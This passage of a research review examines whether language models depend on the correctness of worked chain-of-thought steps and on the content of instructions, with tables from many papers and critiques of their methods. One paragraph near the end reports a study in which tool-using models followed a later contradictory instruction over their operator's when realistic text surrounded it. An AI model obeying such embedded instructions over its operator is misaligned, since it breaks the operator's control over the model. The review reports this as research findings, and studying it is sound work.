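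Wei and colleagues also had three people write correct steps for the same examples. On a task about following coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's steps and 71.4% with another's. Since two correct prompts can differ by 28 points, a corrupted prompt that scores a few points lower may do so because of its wording rather than its errors.

### From random labels to invalid steps

None of those substitutes made the steps wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had tested a similar kind of error in exemplars that have no steps. In each prompt, they replaced the correct labels of 16 examples with labels drawn at random from the same set of options. They ran six models, the largest of them GPT-3, in two ways each, on 26 datasets covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text or choosing the right ending for a sentence.

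Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes did more damage. When the models had to predict a label directly from a text, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Replacing the sample texts with unrelated sentences reduced most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues infer that the models could already do these tasks, and that the examples mainly showed which labels to use, what the texts looked like and how to lay out an answer.

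The result applies only to tasks where the model picks an answer from a short list of options without reasoning in steps. Some losses were also much larger than the average. The model GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences. It also lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, rather than chosen at random and so sometimes right.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built TPD, applied the same idea to worked steps. They tested arithmetic on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, and factual questions on Bamboogle with four. Bamboogle has 125 questions that each require combining facts, for example to identify someone's grandchild.

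The researchers rewrote the steps by hand. Each rewritten example still opens by restating the facts in the question, but the later steps neither follow from those facts nor help to answer the question. This is a bigger change than inserting one wrong number. In one example, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and the question is how many remain after they eat 35. Here are the valid and invalid solutions, slightly shortened.

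| | Valid worked example | Invalid worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Leah had 32 and her sister had 42. | Leah had 32 and her sister had 42. |
| First step | In total they had 32 + 42 = 74. | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. |
| Second step | After eating 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39. | After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39. |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The 6 in the invalid solution has no basis, but much of the example is still sound. It uses the numbers in the question, its arithmetic is correct, its second step uses the result of the first, and it ends in the right answer. Seven of the eight invalid arithmetic examples and two of the four factual ones end in the right answer.

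On 800 GSM8K questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid steps and 39.5% when they included invalid steps. On Bamboogle, where Wang and colleagues scored replies by how closely they matched the correct answer, the corresponding scores were 20.6, 45.2 and 39.4.

Wang and colleagues summarize this as keeping over 80 to 90% of the performance, measured as a share of the whole score, including the points the model gets without any steps. The share of the gain is smaller. On GSM8K, valid steps added 33.1 points and invalid steps added 24.1, or 73% as much. On Bamboogle the share is 76%. The newer text-davinci-003 kept more of the gain, about 92% on GSM8K and 91% on Bamboogle.

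They also argue that there is probably no systematic difference between the two prompts, but their own counts are evidence of one. text-davinci-002 answered 196 of the GSM8K questions correctly with only one of the prompts, 134 with the valid prompt and 62 with the invalid one. That split is far too uneven to be chance. Valid steps did help that model, though much less than one would expect if it were learning to reason from them.

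Wang and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 wrote much the same kind of solution whether the examples in its prompt were valid or invalid. When it reached the right answer after invalid examples, its steps were almost always sound. They conclude that the model had already learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mostly served to show what form the output should take.

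Kojima and colleagues had reported that text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% on GSM8K with zero-shot chain of thought, which used the prompt "Let's think step by step" and no examples. The eight invalid examples produced about the same score. The two papers marked answers differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it also suggests that invalid steps worked mainly by prompting the model to write out its reasoning, and that valid steps added perhaps 8 or 9 points more.

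### Breaking relevance and order

Wang and colleagues divided each solution into two components to find out which features the examples did need. *Bridging objects* are the numbers and equations in arithmetic, or the names in factual questions, that the solution must work through to reach the answer. *Language templates* are the words around them, such as "in total they had".

Either component can lose its *relevance*, its connection to the question, or its *coherence*, the correct order of its parts. Wang and colleagues went back to the valid examples and damaged one property at a time. To make the numbers irrelevant, they gave Leah 19 chocolates and her sister 31, and carried the change through to a final answer of 21. To make the wording irrelevant, they kept the original sums but described Patricia growing her hair to donate it. To remove coherence, they shuffled the numbers, the wording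 or both.

These are the GSM8K scores, with two Google models added. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM with further training on following instructions.

| Worked examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8% | 50.4% | 33.5% | 65.8% |
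| Wording out of order | 25.8% | 41.9% | 21.9% | 63.9% |
| Both out of order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5% | 47.2% | 21.2% | 64.6% |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8% | 51.8% | 20.4% | 64.9% |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Text-davinci-002 did worse with wholly irrelevant steps than with no steps. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its solutions and found that 15 were about something other than the question, often stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. Shuffled wording had a similar effect, and 14 of 20 solutions were out of order.

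So the model did imitate its examples here, even though it ignored the bad logic in the invalid ones. This is probably because the invalid examples were each wrong in a different way, which left no consistent mistake to copy, while the irrelevant examples all changed the subject. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) supports this explanation. Its examples spell out an arithmetic procedure digit by digit. Errors in a minority of the steps lowered accuracy slightly, but when every step contained the error, accuracy fell to nearly 0%.

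The effect of false steps also depends on the number of examples. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, found that false steps in four or five examples did little harm, but false steps in 40 examples halved accuracy on GSM8K and date questions.

The test of irrelevant numbers is flawed because changing the numbers also changed the final answers. An example that gives Leah 21 chocolates instead of 39 is both irrelevant and wrong, so the two effects can't be separated from the score. The test of irrelevant wording avoids this problem because its version of the example still ends in 39. Irrelevant wording lowered text-davinci-002's score by 15.7 points.

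Corrupting the worked steps barely changed Flan-PaLM's scores. All of its scores with steps were between 63.8% and 65.8%, even when the steps were about another subject. Its training had included arithmetic and factual questions with written-out reasoning, so it presumably needed the examples as little more than a cue to start. Wang and colleagues think that corrupted examples generally do less harm the more a model already knows about the task. They also warn that a model with this knowledge may ignore information in its prompt that it should use.

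### Symbols, patterns and text

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) had divided the steps differently a few months earlier in *Text and Patterns*. Their *symbols* are the items the reasoning is about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. *Patterns* are the equations, or a sentence structure that recurs in every example, and *text* is everything else. The researchers changed one of these at a time, mainly with PaLM 62B.

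The results below are for GSM8K and sports understanding, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In the sports examples, the steps give the athlete's sport and the sport the activity belongs to, and the answer is yes if the two match.

| Worked examples | GSM8K | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1% | 71.1% |
| Normal steps | 27.4% | 93.7% |
| Placeholders for the symbols | 25.7% | 92.1% |
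| Wrong patterns | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| No patterns | 21.5% | 79.0% |
| Patterns only | 10.0% | 74.1% |
| Different people and objects in the steps | 16.6% | 69.2% |

For GSM8K, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the numbers in the examples with Greek letters, so that in one problem Shawn starts with α toys instead of 5. Wang and colleagues objected that this and most of the other changes don't make the steps wrong, because the question was changed to match. The objection is fair, since steps written in algebra can still be correct. The result shows only that the model didn't need actual numbers in its examples.

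The wrong patterns do test whether the worked steps need to be valid. On GSM8K, these patterns were false sums such as 5 + 3 = 7, and they reduced the gain from worked examples from 17 points to 14. They did no clear harm on date questions or number sorting. On sports questions, they lowered the model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

The difference probably arises because an example with a wrong sum still shows how to solve the problem, and the model can do its own sums. In the sports examples, comparing the two sports is the entire method. If the steps call a basketball player a soccer player but the answer stays the same, the examples no longer show how the comparison leads to a yes or a no. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh describe correct patterns as "practically immaterial" to success, which holds for three of their four tasks.

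Two other rows agree with results from other groups. Equations without words did not help on GSM8K, as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA. Answering a question about Shawn's toys with steps about Teddy's cookies removed most of the gain, much as the steps about Patricia's hair did.

### A repeat on harder tasks

By 2023, critics had objected that these findings rested on a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the test on all of BBH. They wrote three invalid examples for each task, without tuning them. They could afford to test only one model and chose Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code.

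In one of their examples, the task is to evaluate "not ((not not True))". The reasoning in the worked steps is that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" must mean "not True". Applying the same reasoning again gives False, which happens to be correct.

Averaged across tasks, examples with valid steps did best, those with invalid steps came close behind, and those with only answers came last, though the ranking varied a lot between tasks. The title's "equivalent gains" is slightly too strong, since valid steps kept a lead. The experiment addresses the complaint about too few and too easy tasks, but doubts remain about relying on one model and a single invalid version of each example.

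While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that at least three of the published BBH prompts already contained errors. In one, −41 turns into −61 without explanation, and the steps then multiply −61 by −3 to get 123. Another gives the wrong position after a walk, and the third only misspells a name. The original authors accepted the corrections. Zhang and colleagues took LEAP's BBH examples from the same collection, so some of the "valid" steps in that comparison may also have been faulty.

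Schaeffer and colleagues also left the opening of the invalid Boolean example intact. The example begins with the trigger phrase "Let's think step by step" and a correct reminder that brackets come first and that "not" comes before "and" and "or". So the example they classed as logically invalid had bad steps between a correct rule and the right answer.

The experiment can't show whether the rule was responsible for the result, because every run included it. Corrupting the steps can reveal which features of the steps matter, but it can't show the effect of instructions unless the instructions change as well. Wang and colleagues' arithmetic prompt, by contrast, had no guidelines, only questions and solutions, so written rules can't explain the 24 points that invalid steps added on GSM8K.

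### A task the models couldn't already do

These models could at least partly handle school arithmetic and most of BBH. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) instead used Blocksworld, a planning task that the models mostly failed without help. The model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another, and a program checks whether the plan works. An ordinary planning program solves every problem in the paper's test.

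The simplest problems start with all the blocks on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. Solving one only requires finding the bottom block and then adding the others one at a time. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems when it received only the question, and 5.0% with "Let's think step by step". With worked examples of this exact kind of stacking, it solved 59.3%.

A trigger can't explain that difference. The steps in those examples gave GPT-4 something it couldn't produce when the prompt only asked for reasoning. But GPT-4 doesn't seem to have learned a general method. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply as the required stack grew towards 20, although the method stays the same. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo also failed to apply the method to taller stacks.

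Stechly and colleagues then tried examples that apply more widely. One set explained why the rules allowed each move, an approach that would suit any planning problem. With these examples, GPT-4 solved 6.9% of the stacking problems. Another set showed a method that works for all Blocksworld problems, taking every stack apart and then building the new ones. With this set, GPT-4 solved 51.3% and the other two models solved 37.1%.

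Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the narrowest prompt comes anywhere near the full improvement. For GPT-4 that is an exaggeration, since 51.3% is fairly close to 59.3%. Their better evidence is that the general method brought no meaningful improvement on the full range of Blocksworld problems, which it was meant to cover. They found similar failures on longer versions of older test tasks, including coin flips and joining the last letters of words.

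These results suggest that the content of worked steps matters, but that models don't learn a general procedure from them. GPT-4 seems to have used the examples as a template on a task it couldn't do without them, which worked only when the new problem resembled the examples.

### Wrong steps next to right ones

If invalid steps do so little harm, they might be useful as a warning. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave each example a correct explanation and an incorrect one labelled as wrong. A program made the incorrect explanation by shuffling the numbers, equations and names in the correct one. In one example, James writes 3-page letters to two friends twice a week. The incorrect explanation states that he writes 624 pages a week to each friend, when 624 is the total for the year.

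With four such examples, GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. Its scores on the other five test sets also rose.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the advantage of contrastive examples on GSM8K. With their better answer extraction, contrastive examples did no better than ordinary worked examples, and sometimes did worse. They were promoting a rival method, and their report covers only GSM8K, so the other gains haven't been checked in the same way.

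But Chia and colleagues' baselines look suspicious. On ASDiv, a set of easy word problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 75.8% with examples that gave only answers and 70.8% with ordinary worked examples. Writing out the steps shouldn't make easy arithmetic harder. A marking program that missed some answers in the longer replies would produce this drop.

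## Experiments that change or falsify the instructions

The experiments with corrupted steps tested whether worked examples need to be correct. Other researchers have run similar tests on instructions. They keep the task fixed, change what the instruction says, and check whether the answers change. If a model does as well with a false or irrelevant instruction as with a good one, the content of the good instruction can't explain the model's success.

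### Helpful, misleading and irrelevant phrases

Kojima and colleagues tested their own trigger phrase this way, comparing "Let's think step by step" with 15 other phrases. They used text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Most of the results are below.

| Phrase | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (no phrase) | | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | helpful | 78.7% |
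| First, | helpful | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | helpful | 74.5% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | helpful | 70.3% |
| Let's think | helpful | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | helpful | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7% |
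| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1% |

Kojima and colleagues conclude that a phrase helps if it encourages step-by-step reasoning. The wording matters, but the model may not have treated the phrase as a request. "First," is not a request, yet it came within 1.4 points of the best phrase. Each phrase stood at the start of the model's answer, and the model had to continue from there. An answer that begins with "First," almost has to continue with a step, whereas the easiest way to finish a sentence that begins with the roundness of the earth is to state an answer at once.

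The paper prints one sample answer per phrase, all to a problem in which Megan has 16 pieces of candy and eats 8 a day. After the phrase about reaching an incorrect answer, the model worked through some steps, arrived at 3 days, wrote that this was incorrect, and gave 4. After the phrase about counting, it wrote that the question contained 11 "a"s (it contains 9) and answered 11 days. Both answers count as errors, but the model roughly followed the phrase each time.

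The model can't have aimed for a wrong answer every time, because it would then have scored close to 0%, not 18.7%. Some of the correct answers were also luck. After the restaurant prompt and "Abrakadabra!", the model gave 2.2 and 2.75 days. It then gave the correct answer, 2, in both cases after the second prompt, which requests a final number.

The trigger phrase "Let's think step by step" added little once the prompt contained worked examples. When Kojima and colleagues put it at the start of each of eight worked solutions, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.8% on MultiArith and rose from 48.7% to 51.5% on GSM8K.

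### Ignored, affected or followed

Suppose a prompt contains the logical expression from earlier, `not not (False and not False)`, along with an invented rule that two "not"s in a row count as one. The ordinary answer is False, but under this rule it is True. Three things could happen:

- *The rule has no effect.* The model answers False as often as it would without the rule.
- *The rule has an effect unrelated to its meaning.* The model's accuracy changes, but another sentence in the same place would have changed it just as much, for instance by making the model write out steps.
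- *The model follows the rule.* It answers True, and it also gives the answers that the rule implies for other expressions.

Researchers can use a false rule to test whether a model follows its instructions, as long as they work out what answers the rule would produce. A fall in accuracy alone isn't enough, since a confused model also makes more mistakes. A correct rule doesn't work for this test because a model that ignores "double negation cancels out" gives the same answer as one that applies it.

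### Training with misleading templates

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) used natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two short texts and judges whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories. A template is the fixed wording placed around the two texts.

| Category | Example of the added text |
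|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that "..."? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as: "..."? |
| Extremely misleading | is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. |
| Null | (nothing) |

Most of the models could barely do the task without help, so Webson and Pavlick gave them between 4 and 256 labelled examples. They used the examples to adjust the models' weights, except with GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt. Most of these results therefore show how fast a model learns under a given template, which isn't quite the same as how it responds to a prompt.

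Models learned as fast with the sentence about fish stock as with a proper question, however many examples they were given. With no added text, most models did much worse. The irrelevant sentences therefore helped for some reason other than their meaning. Misleading templates made some models learn more slowly, though extremely misleading ones weren't consistently worse than moderately misleading ones.

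The models were far more sensitive to the meaning of the answer words than to the meaning of the words that described the task. When the researchers swapped "yes" and "no", the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small Google model, was 22.2 points lower after 32 examples. Another model, T0, learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog". According to Webson and Pavlick, people can learn an arbitrary code like that in a few trials.

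### Whether instruction tuning makes the meaning count

T0 had already been through *instruction tuning*, further training on many tasks that each come with written instructions. There is good reason to expect such models to pay more attention to what an instruction says, because if the same passage can come with a request to summarize or translate it, only the instruction shows which output is right. But if every training task has its own recognisable kind of input, a model can learn to identify the task from the input and ignore the instruction.

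Webson and Pavlick tested three versions of T0 without labelled examples. The smallest did equally well with instructive and misleading templates. The most heavily trained version, T0++, did better with instructive templates than with any other category, so the extra training made some difference. Yet T0++ scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the instructive templates. It was not following the instruction in this case, because all the sentences were grammatical and a model that answered the question would have scored only 52.7%.

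Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, deleted parts of instructions instead of falsifying them. They used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks, each with a written definition that is often a paragraph long. Three of the researchers labelled the content of every definition by type, such as a description of the input or a list of allowed labels. The team then deleted one type at a time, retrained the model on the shortened definitions and tested it on other tasks whose definitions lacked the same type. Every prompt also contained two exemplars.

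These are the scores of the largest model, Google's T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. They measure how closely the output matches a reference answer.

| What the prompt says about the task | Score |
|---|---|
| Full definition | 53.6 |
| Definition without secondary details | 52.2 |
| Definition without descriptions of the input | 51.6 |
| Definition with its words in random order | 48.6 |
| Definition without any information about labels | 43.9 |
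| No definition | 44.3 |
| Only a category, domain, reasoning type and list of labels | 53.2 |

Including the whole definition raises scores by about 9 points, and deleting the information about labels removes that entire gain. Part of the effect is format, because a list of labels shows the model which words it may output. Deleting the list lowered scores by 15.9 points on tasks whose labels had not appeared in training, but did not lower them on tasks with familiar labels. Deleting the explanations of what each label means lowered scores by 13.2 points on the tasks with familiar labels. These explanations are close to guidelines because they describe when each answer is correct, so this part of the definition did help through its content.

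Yin and colleagues also wrote a program that removed phrases from a definition as long as accuracy on sample questions didn't fall. It cut 59% of the text for T5-XL, and the score on new questions rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The remaining text was mostly fragments, sometimes without the verb that named the task.

In a similar experiment, Kung and Peng (*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, 2023) tuned a smaller T5 on definitions reduced to a list of labels, or to nothing if the task had no fixed labels. This model scored almost as well as one tuned on the full definitions. They also found that picking at random from the allowed labels scored 42.6% on classification tasks. T5 scored about 13% before tuning and 43% after tuning on a single question per task, so the first 30 points could have come entirely from learning to answer in the right form. With 200 questions per task the score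 reached 52%, which is more than random guessing can explain.

Kung and Peng then tried Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Removing the definitions from its prompts lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points on classification tasks but by 9.6 points on writing tasks, which lack the list of labels that conveys most of what a classification task requires. Alpaca's varied training might also have taught it to use more of an instruction, but Alpaca differs from T5 in too many ways to be sure.

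Crispino, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that the content of instructions can help. They had GPT-4 look up each of 29 datasets on the web and write step-by-step instructions for it. Three weaker instruction-tuned models then used those instructions in place of "Let's think step by step". Accuracy was 6.5% higher on average and 10.5% higher on reasoning tasks.

Crispino and colleagues added the raw facts about each dataset to the ordinary trigger phrase to check whether those facts explained the gain. On AddSub, a set of short arithmetic problems, Llama-2-70b-chat scored 73.2% with the trigger alone, 71.6% with the facts added, and 79.5% with the written instructions. GPT-4 scored 88.1% on the same problems both with its own instructions and with the trigger alone. The instructions may have helped the weaker models by spelling out things that GPT-4 would have done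 anyway.

### When the exemplars disagree with the instruction

In most of these experiments, any exemplars matched the real task. Such exemplars can hide the effect of a bad instruction, because a model can work out the task from them. *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured how much they hide. The researchers took T5 models tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions and replaced each test task's definition with that of another task chosen at random, with and without two correct exemplars.

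The table shows accuracy for the version with 3 billion parameters, averaged over five categories of task that require an exact answer.

| Definition in the prompt | No exemplars | Two exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| Correct, but with its words in random order | 11.0% | 49.5% |
| Another task's definition | 2.2% | 39.9% |

Without exemplars, the model scored only 2% when given the wrong definition. Guessing would do much better on a task with a few fixed labels, so the model must usually have given answers of the wrong type. Most likely, it tried to do what the wrong definition described. If so, the low score suggests that the model used the instruction.

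With two exemplars, accuracy recovered to about the level of a correct definition alone. Gu and colleagues conclude that a random instruction with correct exemplars "mostly outperforms" a correct instruction alone, but it did so in only three of the six categories that require an exact answer.

The definition still mattered when the prompt included exemplars, and the false one lowered the model's score by 13.5 points. The version with 11 billion parameters lost 16.7 points in the same five categories, so the definition's content affected the larger model more. The loss was small on tasks that a pair of exemplars makes obvious, such as correcting grammar, where the larger model's score fell only from 87.8 to 86.3.

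*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that exemplars can also override the meaning of words. It tested six small models on classification tasks whose exemplars used nonsense words as labels. The models gave a sensible label such as "dog" a probability below 0.2% and gave the nonsense words 42% to 67%. Instruction-tuned models did this too when the prompt was plain text. In one of them, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect was much smaller when the prompt used the chat format from its training, but other model families responded differently to the chat format.

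*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) summarizes work by Camassa and Shiller (2026), who gave models a written instruction along with examples that contradict it. As the number of contradictory examples grows, models can switch from following the instruction to copying the pattern in the examples. Scores on standard capability tests poorly predict which models will switch.

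Training can push a model the other way. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained a vision model on tasks that require inferring a rule from example images with answers. When the training prompts also stated the rule, the model relied more on the rule and less on the examples, and shuffling the example answers affected it less. It improved by about 12 points over the untrained model, compared with 17 to 22 points when the rule was hidden. Whether a model relies on the rule or the examples therefore depends partly on which was enough to get the right answers in training.

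Exemplars also don't reliably help a model follow an instruction, even when they are consistent with it. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on very simple directives. Adding three exemplars increased the share of acceptable answers for 12 of them. Size didn't predict which models benefited, since the Qwen models with 3 and 32 billion parameters improved but those with 7 and 14 billion did not.

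### Rules that contradict the usual answer

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, published a test in which the instruction and the model's usual behavior call for different answers. They gave each model the same questions twice, once with a normal instruction and once with one of these:

- On multiple-choice questions, choose an incorrect option.
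- On texts with a positive or negative sentiment, give the opposite sentiment.
- On arithmetic word problems, give twice the correct answer.

Each task used three datasets and three wordings of each instruction. One wording for sentiment was "First determine the correct sentiment of the text. Then output the opposite sentiment label." The models were five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with reasoning mode switched off. For the first two tasks, the program compared only the probabilities of the allowed answers, so a badly formatted reply couldn't affect the score.

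Farajidizaji and Raina looked at the questions that a model got right under the normal instruction and counted how often it gave the same correct answer under the contrary one:

failure rate = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) ÷ (questions answered correctly under the normal instruction).

The count includes only questions the model can solve, because otherwise a model that is bad at arithmetic would appear to follow the instructions. The table shows the failure rates, averaged over the three datasets for each task.

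| Parameters | Choose a wrong option | Give the opposite sentiment | Double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 82% | 96% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 91% | 89% | 23% |
| 4 billion | 49% | 33% | 25% |
| 9 billion | 20% | 42% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The smallest models mostly answered as if they had been given the usual instruction. The 0.8-billion-parameter model could classify sentiment with 82% to 93% accuracy, but it almost never reversed its answer when instructed to. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that an instruction had no effect.

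The largest model did follow the instructions. Random guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time, so a rate of 2% means the model was identifying the correct option and avoiding it rather than answering out of confusion. The 9-billion-parameter model's results are harder to interpret because its 20% on multiple choice and 42% on sentiment are not far below the 25% and 50% that guessing would give.

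The variation between wordings suggests that the 9-billion-parameter model followed some instructions and ignored others. On a set of sentences from financial news, its average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, which all meant the same thing. With a spread that large, the model must have failed more than 80% of the time on at least one wording and less than 10% on another.

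The arithmetic column is less reliable. The program checked only whether the model had given the original answer, not whether it had doubled it. If the original answer was 10, both 20 and 17 counted as successes. The 2-billion-parameter model could solve only 6% of the MultiArith problems even under the normal instruction, so its failure rate on arithmetic is low partly because its wrong answers counted as successes. The largest model's failure rate on MultiArith was 18%, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model, so size didn't always help.

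These results show that a large enough model can use the content of an instruction even when the instruction contradicts the answer the model would normally give. They don't show that a correct guideline would improve its reasoning, because doubling or reversing an answer only changes what the model does after solving the problem. The test also covers only one model family, answering without a reasoning trace.

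Large instruction-tuned models can also fail to follow simple instructions to modify an answer, according to Farajidizaji and Raina's account of Murthy and colleagues (2025). Fu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems with added constraints and found that models that were better at mathematics weren't necessarily better at meeting the constraints.

Even when a model obeys an instruction, it may do so because of the instruction's position in the prompt. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes a test in which a model working with files and tools received two contradictory instructions, one from the operator who had set it up and one that came later. When realistic text surrounded the instructions, models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. OpenAI's gpt-oss models obeyed the operator in 76% to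 85% of cases when the two instructions stood alone, but in 46% to 70% when the same instructions were surrounded by realistic text.

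## Prompt optimisation that tunes instructions and examples separately

In prompt optimisation, a program tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. It can rewrite the instruction, choose the examples, or both. Researchers can therefore give each kind of search the same budget and see which raises accuracy more.

### The search problem

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, write a prompt as

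P(x) = [I, e₁, …, eₖ, x],

where I is the instruction, e₁ to eₖ are the exemplars and x is the question. The program has a validation set of n questions xᵢ with known answers yᵢ, and it looks for the prompt with the highest average score on them:

P* = argmax over P of (1/n) Σ g(f(P(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Here f is the model's reply and g is its score, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An instruction search varies the instruction I, and an exemplar search varies the examples e₁ to eₖ. The final score comes from separate test questions, because the best validation score among many prompts is usually partly due to luck.

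Wan and colleagues used 26 BBH tasks, with 20% of each task's questions for validation and 80% for testing (50 and 200 for a task with 250 questions). They tested three Google models, PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and checked the main findings on GPT-3.5. A stronger Google model wrote the new instructions. Every prompt asked for the final answer between the same two tags, which should keep the effect of answer format small.

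All the instruction searches started from "Let's think step by step" and could test up to 32 prompts on the validation set. There were four methods:

- *APE* paraphrases the best instructions so far, tests the paraphrases and repeats.
- *OPRO* gives the stronger model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one.
- *ProTeGi* collects wrong answers, has the stronger model criticise the instruction that led to them, and rewrites it.
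- *PromptAgent* also works from errors, but plans its revisions with a tree search.

(Chen and colleagues also compared FGT with APE and PromptAgent.)

The worked examples required no extra labelled data. Whenever the model answered a validation question correctly, the question and the model's full reply became a candidate example. Most methods put three of these in the prompt. The simplest picks them at random, and others pick those most similar to the test question or a varied set. Two methods search for a good set. *Random search* draws 32 sets of three and keeps the one with the best validation score. *Mutation* tests eight sets, makes eight copies of the best one, each with one example swapped, and continues for four rounds.

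### What tuning each part gained

These are PaLM 2's average test scores.

| Instruction | No examples | Random examples | Random search | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.30% | 66.91% | 71.16% | 72.92% |
| OPRO | 63.04% | 68.50% | 73.02% | 73.06% |
| APE | 64.96% | 69.11% | 75.88% | 76.25% |
| PromptAgent | 65.66% | 67.65% | 72.51% | 72.77% |
| ProTeGi | 68.13% | 70.81% | 75.90% | 77.29% |

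Adding examples raised accuracy with every instruction. With APE's instructions, accuracy rose from 64.96% without examples to 76.25% with the best exemplar search. Three random examples with the untuned instruction gave higher accuracy than three of the four instruction searches did without examples.

Tuning the instruction with ProTeGi added 7.8 points without examples and 4.4 points with examples found by mutation, an average of 6.1. Adding those examples gained 12.6 points with the untuned instruction and 9.2 with the tuned one, an average of 10.9. The gains overlap, so doing both added about 3.5 points less than the sum of the separate gains.

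Wan and colleagues nevertheless describe tuning both as "greater than the sum of its parts". For PaLM 2, the separate gains add up to 20.5 points, but the combined gain was 17.0. Their claim holds in a weaker sense, when the total number of tests is fixed. With 32 tests, PaLM 2 scored 72.9% when all of them went to examples and 76.4% when 8 went to ProTeGi's instructions and 24 to examples. The second score was nearly as high as with 32 tests for each.

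Their best-known claim is that prompts with searched examples and an untuned instruction usually beat prompts with a tuned instruction and random examples. The table below uses ProTeGi to tune the instructions and random search to choose the examples. It includes MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model and test | Tuned instruction, random examples | Untuned instruction, searched examples |
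|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BBH | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BBH | 72.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BBH | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5, 11 BBH tasks | 72.2% | 76.8% |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MMLU | 71.6% | 71.4% |

Searched examples scored higher than searched instructions in five of the six rows, but twice by less than a point. Each BBH average is based on about 5,000 test questions, which gives it a standard error of about 0.6 points, and repeating the search could find a different prompt. With the mutation search, the examples' lead on BBH grows to 2.1 points for PaLM 2, but examples and instructions tie for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

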